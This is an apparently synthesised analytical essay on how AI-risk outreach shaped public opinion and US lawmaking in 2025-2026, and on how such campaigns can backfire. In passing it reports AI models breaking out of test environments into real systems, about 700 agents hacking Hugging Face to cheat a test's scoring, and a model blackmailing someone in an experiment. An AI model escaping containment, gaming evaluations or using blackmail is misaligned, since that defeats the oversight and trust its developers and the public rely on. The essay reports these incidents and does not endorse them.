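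Trippenbach and colleagues cite both films as examples of media that raised an issue's salience and mobilised the public. The studies support the weaker claim that a famous film can make a danger more salient and get a few people to act for a couple of months. They give little reason to expect a film to change opinion or policy permanently.

### How concern about AI rose

AI risk also got a burst of publicity in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and the one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

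Although few people were searching, around 60% in various polls said that losing control of AI concerned them, and this share held steady. On a broader question from Pew, the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. Much of this concern had little to do with extinction. Pew asked the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. Of these, 27% wrote about people losing abilities and connections with one another, while 17%, or about one in ten of all adults, wrote about losing control of AI.

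Public concern about AI started low and rose later. Early in 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm run by David Shor, reported that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues by importance, although no issue had risen more over the previous year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported from the same firm's polling that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. This sounds far more dramatic, but it is compatible with AI ranking 29th because those three issues could rank lower still.

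*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, called the Blue Rose survey a messaging document because the survey's last slide showed that it aimed to find out which statements about AI win support for Democrats. This is a good reason to be careful with questions that ask people to choose between slogans. It matters less for AI's rank among 39 issues, and even less for changes in that rank over time.

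A bigger problem is that voters who call AI important may be thinking about their electricity bills rather than superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Americans were evenly split on data centres until February and March 2026, when a majority turned against them. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% worried that electricity rates would go up. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* predicts that higher prices will be an even better target for politicians than data centres, which affect only some places and are defended by unions.

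Making AI a political issue doesn't necessarily get people involved in politics. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* describes experiments that gave people in several countries competing arguments about AI's effects on the economy. The arguments changed people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less likely to take political action.

### A book, a documentary and 400 briefings

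In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone and that governments must stop companies from building it. Trippenbach and colleagues thought such a stark message would make most people defensive. Apart from Soares's talk at Harvard, there is little data on how the book's argument affects audiences.

The book's best-known convert is Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Mowshowitz writes that the book convinced Casar of the danger, which prepared him and others to react when AI models later broke out of their tests. This is a second-hand account from someone who shares the book's view of the danger. If it is right, Trippenbach and colleagues could still be correct about most readers, because a book can put off many people and still succeed by persuading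 a lawmaker.

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in cinemas on 27 March 2026. Its co-director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks whether this is a terrible time to have a child. He interviews Yudkowsky, several critics of the AI industry, some enthusiasts, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One interviewee, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, hoped the documentary would do for AI what Gore's film did for climate change. The documentary ends with Harris's call to action and a QR code that links to a website.

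Researchers could evaluate the film as Jacobsen evaluated Gore's *An Inconvenient Truth*, by comparing areas near the cinemas that showed it with areas farther away. They could measure visits to the website or letters to Congress from each area. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The film may also have reached mainly people who were already worried, as Time magazine suspected of Gore's.

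Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, accuses the film of treating predictions of doom as equal to expert opinion and of leaving false claims unchallenged. Three of the claims are worth checking:

- An interviewee says that Anthropic's model learned to blackmail someone on its own. Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers put strong pressure on the model and went through hundreds of prompts before it did so. The film should have mentioned this, but nobody had trained the model to blackmail people, so the claim is misleading and not simply false.
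- Connor Leahy, who works with ControlAI, says that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt points out that laws on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection already apply to AI. They do, though they mostly govern how companies use it and say little about whether a new system is safe to build.
- The journalist Karen Hao warns that data centres could leave people without drinking water. This is the weakest of the three. In Maricopa County, a dry part of Arizona, data centres used about 905 million gallons in a year and golf courses used 29 billion.

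The sandwich comparison is also a small piece of evidence that campaigners influence politicians. According to Weiss-Blatt, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute used it repeatedly, and Senator Bernie Sanders later used it too.

Between November 2024 and August 2026, ControlAI briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. More than 30 Canadian lawmakers supported its campaign, as did over 125 British lawmakers, slightly more than the 112 Alfour had reported. The British supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, but make up fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses of Parliament. Comparing what these lawmakers and others do when AI is in the news would test the briefings better than counting signatures.

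### September 2026

Some members of Congress were worried well before the autumn. In April, Carrier Management (2026) reported on a meeting about AI where Representative Maxwell Frost doubted that Congress would put sensible guardrails in place and imagined the house being on fire ten years later. In July, Representative Ted Lieu said he couldn't name any law with guardrails on AI that House Republican leaders had passed that term (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026).

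That summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. The order of what followed matters for working out what caused it:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 August | Casar and 18 other House Democrats ask for public hearings with the heads of AI companies; Sanders asks three companies to pause development |
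| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 9 September | Members of both parties respond to Coxon |
| 14 September | President Trump calls warnings of catastrophe a hoax |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil their bill |

Coxon, 27, had worked for three years on the early stages of training large models, mostly at OpenAI, and had moved to Anthropic only that summer. In a thread on X, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Coxon also warned that people who build AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

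The post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares this with posts about two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million in two days. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) said Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people. The number of people is probably lower, since X counts repeat views by the same person. Even so, the post got at least 16 times as many views as Leike's.

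Politicians responded to the thread within a day. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said on television that he had read the whole thread and found it highly concerning. Lieu called it "exhibit number 739" for passing a bill on an AI kill switch. Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, went to Washington to see one representative, and about six came through the room. They asked how much time was left and what they should do.

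According to Shor's figures, quoted by Mowshowitz, AI's salience to the public rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year. It still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, roughly level with crime, but that was seven places higher than at the start of the year.

### Was it the events, the insider or the earlier outreach?

The break-outs explain much of what lawmakers did. Casar, Sanders and their colleagues wrote their August letters about the hacking, as Common Dreams' *Progressive Caucus Chair Leads Demand for AI CEOs to Testify* reported at the time. They announced the ban five days before Coxon resigned. At a later Senate hearing on rogue AI, Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, displayed a slide about the Hugging Face break-in. One person who watched the hearing thought every senator there already knew plenty about it. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation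 reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's post with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back one bill. But Cruz and Sanders had both been working on AI legislation before the post, so the post may only have sped them up.

Events alone explain the public's reaction less well. Shor's comparison year included the weeks when the companies disclosed the break-outs. If those disclosures had been enough to alarm voters, most of the rise in salience should have come in July and August. But most people in Engagious's focus groups that summer hadn't heard of the Hugging Face incident. Many people may have learned of it from Coxon's post.

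Perhaps people believed Coxon because he was an insider. Someone who resigns gives up a salary, whereas sceptics suspect company chiefs of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful. Other insiders also backed him up, which is support no campaign group could have supplied. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, and a colleague called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

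But Leike and Sharma were insiders too, and so were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Leike, Hinton and Sutskever were far better known than Coxon. Being an insider wasn't enough to get this reaction. Coxon's warning differed from theirs mainly in coming after the break-outs and after voters had turned against data centres.

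Luck may also have played a part. Lichtenberg describes research on cascades, in which people adopt a belief because many others seem to hold it. A cascade can start with something as trivial as which accounts share a post first, and it can spread a true warning or a false one. So the huge number of views is not evidence that Coxon was more credible than Sharma.

The case for earlier outreach rests mostly on what was already in place when the public began to pay attention. The bill existed, and one of its sponsors had reportedly read the book. Lawmakers with questions could call Soares. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose *AI 2027* scenario was the subject of AI in Context's first video, testified at the Senate hearing. The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* describes a large conference on AI's risks that the Future of Life Institute held in Washington in the week after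 Coxon's post. The institute presumably began planning it long before.

Some evidence suggests the opposite. Soares thought the lawmakers he met were asking basic questions for the first time, which suggests years of books and videos hadn't reached them. The plans Casar described to Semafor in mid-August focused on privacy and surveillance (*Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push*, 2026). Even if the book had convinced him that superintelligence could kill everyone, he wasn't yet making that his main message.

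The most likely explanation combines all three. The break-outs made the danger believable, Coxon's post told a mass audience about it, and earlier outreach affected what some politicians asked for. Without the outreach, Congress would probably still have wanted hearings about AI models that hack other companies, but a senator seems less likely to have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence within weeks if nobody had spent years arguing for one. That would be a real achievement for the campaigners, though much less than causing the whole rise in concern.

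### How could researchers tell the explanations apart?

Weekly polling figures would help most. If Blue Rose published AI's salience for each week from June to October, readers could see how much it rose after each disclosure and after Coxon's post. The firm could also ask people why they think AI is important, to separate fear of losing control from anger about electricity bills. Measuring salience again in early 2027 would show whether the rise lasted. The effect of *An Inconvenient Truth* on offset purchases had almost disappeared by the fifth month, which for Coxon's post would be January.

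Researchers could test whether insiders are more persuasive by showing three groups the same warning, attributed to a researcher who had just resigned in one group, a campaigner in another and a company's chief executive in the third. Half of each group would first read about the break-outs. If the break-outs made all three speakers much more convincing, events would be the better explanation. If only the researcher became more convincing, campaigners would do better to help insiders speak than to make more videos.

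ControlAI could test whether its briefings prepare lawmakers to speak publicly about AI risk. Suppose it took 400 lawmakers, invited a randomly chosen 200 to briefings in the spring, and invited the rest in the winter. If 60 of the first group and 30 of the second spoke publicly about AI risk in September, the invitations would have prompted about 30 lawmakers to speak. The comparison has to include invited lawmakers who declined, since those who accept are probably more interested to begin with.

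Without such an experiment, researchers could still interview members of Congress and their staff about when they first took AI risk seriously. They should do this soon and check the answers against emails and diaries where they can, because a politician may prefer to credit a famous event over a lobbyist's briefing, while a campaigner has an incentive to credit the briefing.

### What did lawmakers do?

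The Sanders and Casar bill is the boldest result so far. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is so broad that companies and regulators might argue over whether some existing models already meet it.

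The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements. Casar compares these with the nuclear treaties that the United States signed with the Soviet Union. In an interview for WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he cited a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, in which about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban and 25% opposed it. However, AI's low salience suggests that few of those supporters would base their vote on the issue.

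The opposition is strong. Trump said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, argued that China wouldn't stop if America did. The industry's political action committee, Leading the Future, had already spent millions to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who championed state rules on AI.

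A more modest bill from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, may have better prospects. They presented it as a small step that nearly everyone should be able to accept. Leading the Future hadn't endorsed it but praised them for working across party lines, and a senior OpenAI executive asked Obernolte how he could help. This could mean the bill is sensible, or that it requires little of the companies.

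Regulators could act without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, opened an investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI over the hacking incidents and the companies' loss of control of their models. California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena about the Hugging Face break-in. Breaking into another company's computers is already illegal, so neither regulator needed to believe that AI could cause extinction.

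## How can awareness-raising backfire?

A campaign can alarm people and still leave the world less safe. Critics and supporters of outreach have suggested that it might use up public trust too early, draw attention away from other problems, put people off a good argument, divide them along party lines, speed up the race to build AI, or cause distress and violence. There is good evidence of organised attacks on campaigners' motives. Most of the other harms are plausible, but nobody knows how large they are.

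### Could the alarm come too early?

In 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to set up CSER, worried that warnings about extinction had succeeded too soon. Famous scientists and political leaders had just staked their reputations on the issue, but he thought that AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away. By 2028, people might have seen many benefits from AI and some harms, but nothing close to extinction. The politicians who had spoken up would look foolish, and might refuse to do so again just as the real danger was growing.

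One reply was that AI would keep doing impressive things in the meantime, so few people would dismiss the warnings. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted this as a strong counterargument. Another reader thought progress could have the opposite effect, because people who benefit from AI and see no disaster may decide that campaigners tried to slow down something wonderful.

So far, events fit the first reply better. About 700 AI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, mostly to find out how a test was scoring them so that they could cheat, according to an investigation described in Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to 90 of the 500 leading open problems in mathematics, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189*. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, politicians in both American parties reacted more strongly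 than they had to any of four earlier alarms, according to Fortune (2026). If people had grown tired of warnings, this fifth one should have drawn the weakest response. In Britain, a former Treasury minister also called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

But the fifth warning came weeks after the break-outs, so it doesn't show how people would have reacted after a quiet summer. A long quiet period also wouldn't prove the warnings wrong, though few voters would see it that way. If the chance of a catastrophe were 3% a year, the chance of getting through ten years without one would be 74%.

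Campaigners make this problem worse when they attach a year to the danger. The first AI in Context video did this by telling the story of *AI 2027*. Many viewers will remember the year better than any caveats, and may decide in January 2028 that the forecast failed. In an interview reposted by seemorerocks as *He Risked Everything To Warn You*, Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, says superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade. The follow-up to the scenario is titled *AI 2040: Plan A*.

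Coxon also warned of disaster by the end of the decade. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon but found the account of the two companies plausible and disconcerting, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. A campaign that relies on companies' behaviour rather than a predicted date would keep the support of people like Marcus.

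Ó hÉigeartaigh advised campaigners to say plainly that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, and that it could take well over a decade. They can still argue for acting now, because it might come sooner and good rules take years to write. A successful campaign may still look like a false alarm. If governments require safety tests and no disaster follows, sceptics will say there was never any danger. Publishing the near misses that the tests catch would help answer them.

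### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. A House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

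Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not tone. The table shows how reading about extinction changed people's ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, compared with reading no headlines.

| Question about immediate harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
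|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Can AI cause them? (1–10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| How likely are they within ten years? (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How much would they matter? (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. When they asked the same question in June with a larger sample, the fall didn't reappear, and the result was precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points. The fall in May was probably due to chance, but it could be a real effect that depends on details of that experiment, which, unlike the June one, included British participants and asked each person about only one immediate harm.

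These ratings only partly address the critics' concern, though, because people can rate two dangers as serious and still have time to act on only one. The first two experiments also asked people to rank the harms, which forces a choice, but the article gives results only for the separate ratings.

Governments and donors also have to choose which AI harms to prioritize. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments provide little evidence about funding, expertise or regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make already documented harms less visible. This form of the distraction argument is still conjecture. Researchers could test it by counting the hearings, grants and agency staff devoted to each kind of harm before and after the 2023 statement on extinction.

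Campaigners can reduce conflict with people working on present harms by asking for rules that address both those harms and catastrophic risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that people working on present harms had already proposed outside testing, licensing and legal liability for AI companies, and safety advocates wanted much the same things. He urged safety advocates not to antagonise these potential allies, who would look right if the next few years brought biased systems and job losses but no catastrophe.

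### Does a bad first impression last?

Vaughan's worry about crude versions of an idea resembles inoculation theory in psychology, which holds that hearing a weak argument together with its rebuttal makes people resist a stronger one. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raised a related worry that people would take AI risk less seriously if it reminded them of science fiction.

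Video platforms reward creators for making a strong first impression, whether or not it is fair. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Spartz's video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it drew 10 million views. The new word came from a detail in Anthropic's paper, but viewers who later learn how artificial the experiment was may still feel that the title tricked them.

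The first AI in Context video attracted more detailed criticism. A reader of Messinger's review thought that it should have given much more prominence to three caveats about the *AI 2027* scenario:

- The forecast depends heavily on its authors' personal judgement, so viewers who don't share or trust that judgement have little reason to accept it.
- Critics say the authors' choices in building their model largely determine the date it predicts, whatever data they put in.
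- The forecast extends a trend measured by METR, a research group that tracks how long a task AI can complete, and several critics think the measurements can't support such predictions.

The same reader objected that the video made experts sound more united than they were. In a 2025 survey, 76% of AI experts thought existing approaches were unlikely to lead to human-level AI. In a 2023 survey, researchers' median forecasts for human-level AI were 20 to 90 years later than the date in the scenario.

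These surveys are now weak evidence about timing, because both came before the AI results of 2026. Researchers can also doubt that current methods will produce human-level AI and still think such AI would be dangerous. In a December 2024 survey, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment at 10%, although Smartmania notes that only about a tenth of those contacted replied. The first caveat matters even if the scenario comes true, because viewers can't judge a forecast properly without knowing how much of it is guesswork.

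The video may still have made a good impression on most people. Of those who clicked "like" or "dislike", 97.3% liked it. Some commenters called it speculative, too trusting of claims about AI's abilities, or fear-mongering. People who found it silly may have left without rating it or commenting, and nobody has tested whether they became harder to persuade.

Researchers could show a weak video to half of the participants in a trial and an unrelated one to the rest, then show everyone a strong video a week later. If the people who had seen the weak video ended up less convinced than the others, that would be good evidence of lasting harm. The researchers would need to compare final opinions rather than how much the strong video changed them, because the weak video might already have persuaded some people.

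Checking each sentence for errors wouldn't be enough to prevent bad impressions. A LessWrong reader who checked another AI risk video, featuring the actor Stephen Fry, found only one plainly false statement but several misleading ones, and wouldn't have recommended it. Messinger's team already has technical advisers approve its videos, but it could also ask an informed sceptic to watch each one before release and identify any false conclusions a fair-minded viewer would draw.

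### Who is paying for the message?

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) explains that Sacks relied on research by Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, the largest being Coefficient Giving. Sacks also cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

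Donors' money doesn't explain the polls. The $1 billion covers efforts to study and reduce the risk as well as publicity, and China and the United States differ in many other ways that affect how people see AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which aren't the fears the donors talk about. Pew's survey supports this, since only about one adult in ten wrote about losing control of AI. If donors had manufactured public opinion, far more people would presumably have mentioned that risk.

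Funding can make viewers suspicious even when it hasn't changed what a creator says. After watching the YouTuber Hank Green's videos on AI, a blogger at fromjason.xyz noted that the sources included Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI, and described the groups behind AI warnings as lobbying firms dressed up as academic nonprofits. Green had made a sponsored video with ControlAI for his science channel. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wanted viewers to hear a variety of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews that included critics of AI hype. He also said he leaned towards thinking it silly that AI would kill us, which viewers couldn't have learned from a label saying who paid for the video.

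In September 2026 Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about refusing to accept sponsorship for warning about AI. Refusing protects a creator's own credibility, but viewers who learn about such offers may start to doubt everyone who warns about AI, including people who have never taken any money.

Opponents of AI safety advocacy also pay creators. Wired reported that Build American AI, a group with links to the industry, was paying influencers to promote the opposite message. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets attacking AI safety advocates and sorted them into nine lines of attack. All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation. Many of the tweets came from accounts tied to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or industry-funded political groups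 such as Leading the Future.

As a campaigner, Johnston is not neutral. The analysis also can't show what share of all criticism comes from the industry, because Johnston searched for accounts that were spreading these attacks. Some of the most active critics had no known ties to the industry, and Johnston accepts that the safety groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny. Still, the evidence is enough to show that people with money at stake are helping to spread distrust of the campaigners.

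#### Disclosure and editorial control

Viewers who know that a group paid for a video also need to know how much influence the group had over it. The sponsor might have chosen the subject, supplied the facts, or had the right to change the script. One scheme that sought money on Manifund recruited creators with 10,000 to 100,000 followers to cover topics from partners including the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI. It described a process of written briefs, quality control and performance tracking. The Future of Life Institute tells applicants that it wants creators who can explain subjects such as misaligned goals and the concentration of power in large technology companies. A funder can therefore shape what an audience hears by choosing which creators to support, even if it never edits a script.

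Sponsors can't correct mistakes if they stay out of the script, but checking every line makes it harder to believe that the creator is independent. As a reasonable compromise, the sponsor could point out factual errors but leave the conclusions to the creator. The creator could publish the brief and payment terms, and the sponsor could promise to pay in full even if the creator remained unconvinced.

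Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI might escape human control, has been unusually open about the limits of its publicity. It published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies and acknowledged that they weren't a representative sample because it had found them through its contacts. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious because an AI company pays her salary.

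#### Has the issue become partisan?

Some political leaders are trying to turn AI safety into a partisan issue. The White House shared a post from a Pentagon account saying that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Mowshowitz sees the attacks on effective altruism as an attempt at negative polarization, getting people to reject an idea because they dislike the people who hold it. Merve Hickok, president of the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that funding for both camps had polarized the field. In her view, policymakers now treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist, just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

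So far, AI policy has not divided voters by party. In polling from autumn 2026 quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action on AI, even after the pollsters had raised the risk from China. That support could become partisan if people come to associate the subject with one party. The boldest bill in Congress comes from two politicians on the left, so campaigners who want to avoid a partisan split have good reason to look for conservative sponsors and to support more modest bills that already have them.

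### Could warnings speed up the race?

Warning that AI could overpower humanity implies that AI will be extremely powerful, which is why Karnofsky thought careless warnings could encourage an AI race. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really presenting their own work as hugely important and worthy of enormous investment. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* similarly argues that AI's boosters and doomsayers both end up advertising its power.

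In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects the idea that companies invented the danger to sell their products. Most researchers who answered the December 2024 survey were academics with no company affiliation, so they had no product to promote. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. A writer in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, also asked why a company about to sell shares would tell the country that its product might kill everyone.

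This is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere. But sincere warnings can still attract investment, so Alexander's evidence doesn't show what effect they have. Amodei's career gives some reason for concern. He warned in 2017 that companies might neglect safety in an arms race, and later co-founded a company that is now one of the leaders in that race. His fear of AI didn't keep him out of the industry, and may have been one of his reasons for starting the company.

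Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is a clearer example of someone attracting money after warning about AI. In his long 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence was close and that America needed to take its dangers seriously. He then started an investment fund with the same name. It still had $10 billion in assets after heavy losses in July 2026, according to articles listed in *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH* (Shapira, 2026).

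Both examples involve experts and long arguments, not videos for the public. Investors and generals already know that AI is important, so one more explainer video probably adds very little to the race. The danger was probably greater ten years ago, when fewer of them were paying attention. It may still matter in countries whose leaders haven't yet decided how much to spend on AI, or among students choosing what to work on.

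A video is now most likely to have this effect through recruitment. A viewer who wants to make AI safe may take a job at an AI company and end up making its models more capable. Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk becoming too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. Researchers could ask engineers who build more capable models what first drew them to AI. If many named a book or video about AI's dangers, people who make such material would have to count those careers among its harms.

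Some viewers complained that the first AI in Context video presented events as a contest between America and China. This framing may leave people more worried about losing to China than about losing control of AI. Creators can lower this risk by explaining why winning the race wouldn't protect the winner, as Karnofsky advised.

### Can fear lead to distress or violence?

In spring 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that an online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Industry figures, including senior OpenAI executive Chris Lehane, blamed inflammatory language from "doomers".

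Nobody has shown that the book or any other warning caused the attack, and the attacker might have found another grievance without the book. Experiments of the usual size can't settle whether such warnings lead to violence. If a message led one person in a million to consider violence, a study of 3,000 people would almost certainly miss the effect, but an audience of 100 million would include about 100 such people.

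In a debate that Shapira hosted and announced in *NEW*, an anonymous critic argued to Yudkowsky that telling people "everyone dies" could incite unstable individuals to attack AI researchers and their families. Yudkowsky replied that the chance of extinction was too high for him to stay silent. This is a good reason to warn people, but campaigners are still responsible for how they do it. They can condemn violence clearly, criticise companies' decisions without presenting individual employees as murderers, and give frightened people a lawful way to help. An attack would also help opponents who want to portray the whole movement as extremist.

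Distress is probably much more common than violence, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In Shapira's *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*, two Hollywood producers who lost their jobs early in the AI boom say they are scared of a catastrophe and discuss whether people should still have children. Fear didn't seem to paralyse the people in Roniger's experiment, but Americans felt less able to make a difference after the broadcast of *The Day After*.

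People may cope better if a warning comes with something they can do. Fortune (2026) reported that the journalist Taylor Lorenz criticised Coxon for spreading fear without specific examples of negligence that anyone could correct, and predicted that this would lead to terrible policy. Coxon's main request was to fellow AI researchers, so most readers of the post learned that they were in danger but not how to help. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer on AI safety whom Shapira interviewed in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026), has warned against spreading the idea that the situation is hopeless.

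Researchers could measure distress cheaply in any trial of a video by giving viewers a short anxiety questionnaire before the video, straight after it and a month later. They could show half the viewers a version that ends with the danger and the other half one that ends with a realistic request, such as sending a letter. If the second group felt less anxious and sent more letters, creators would have two good reasons to end their videos with a request.
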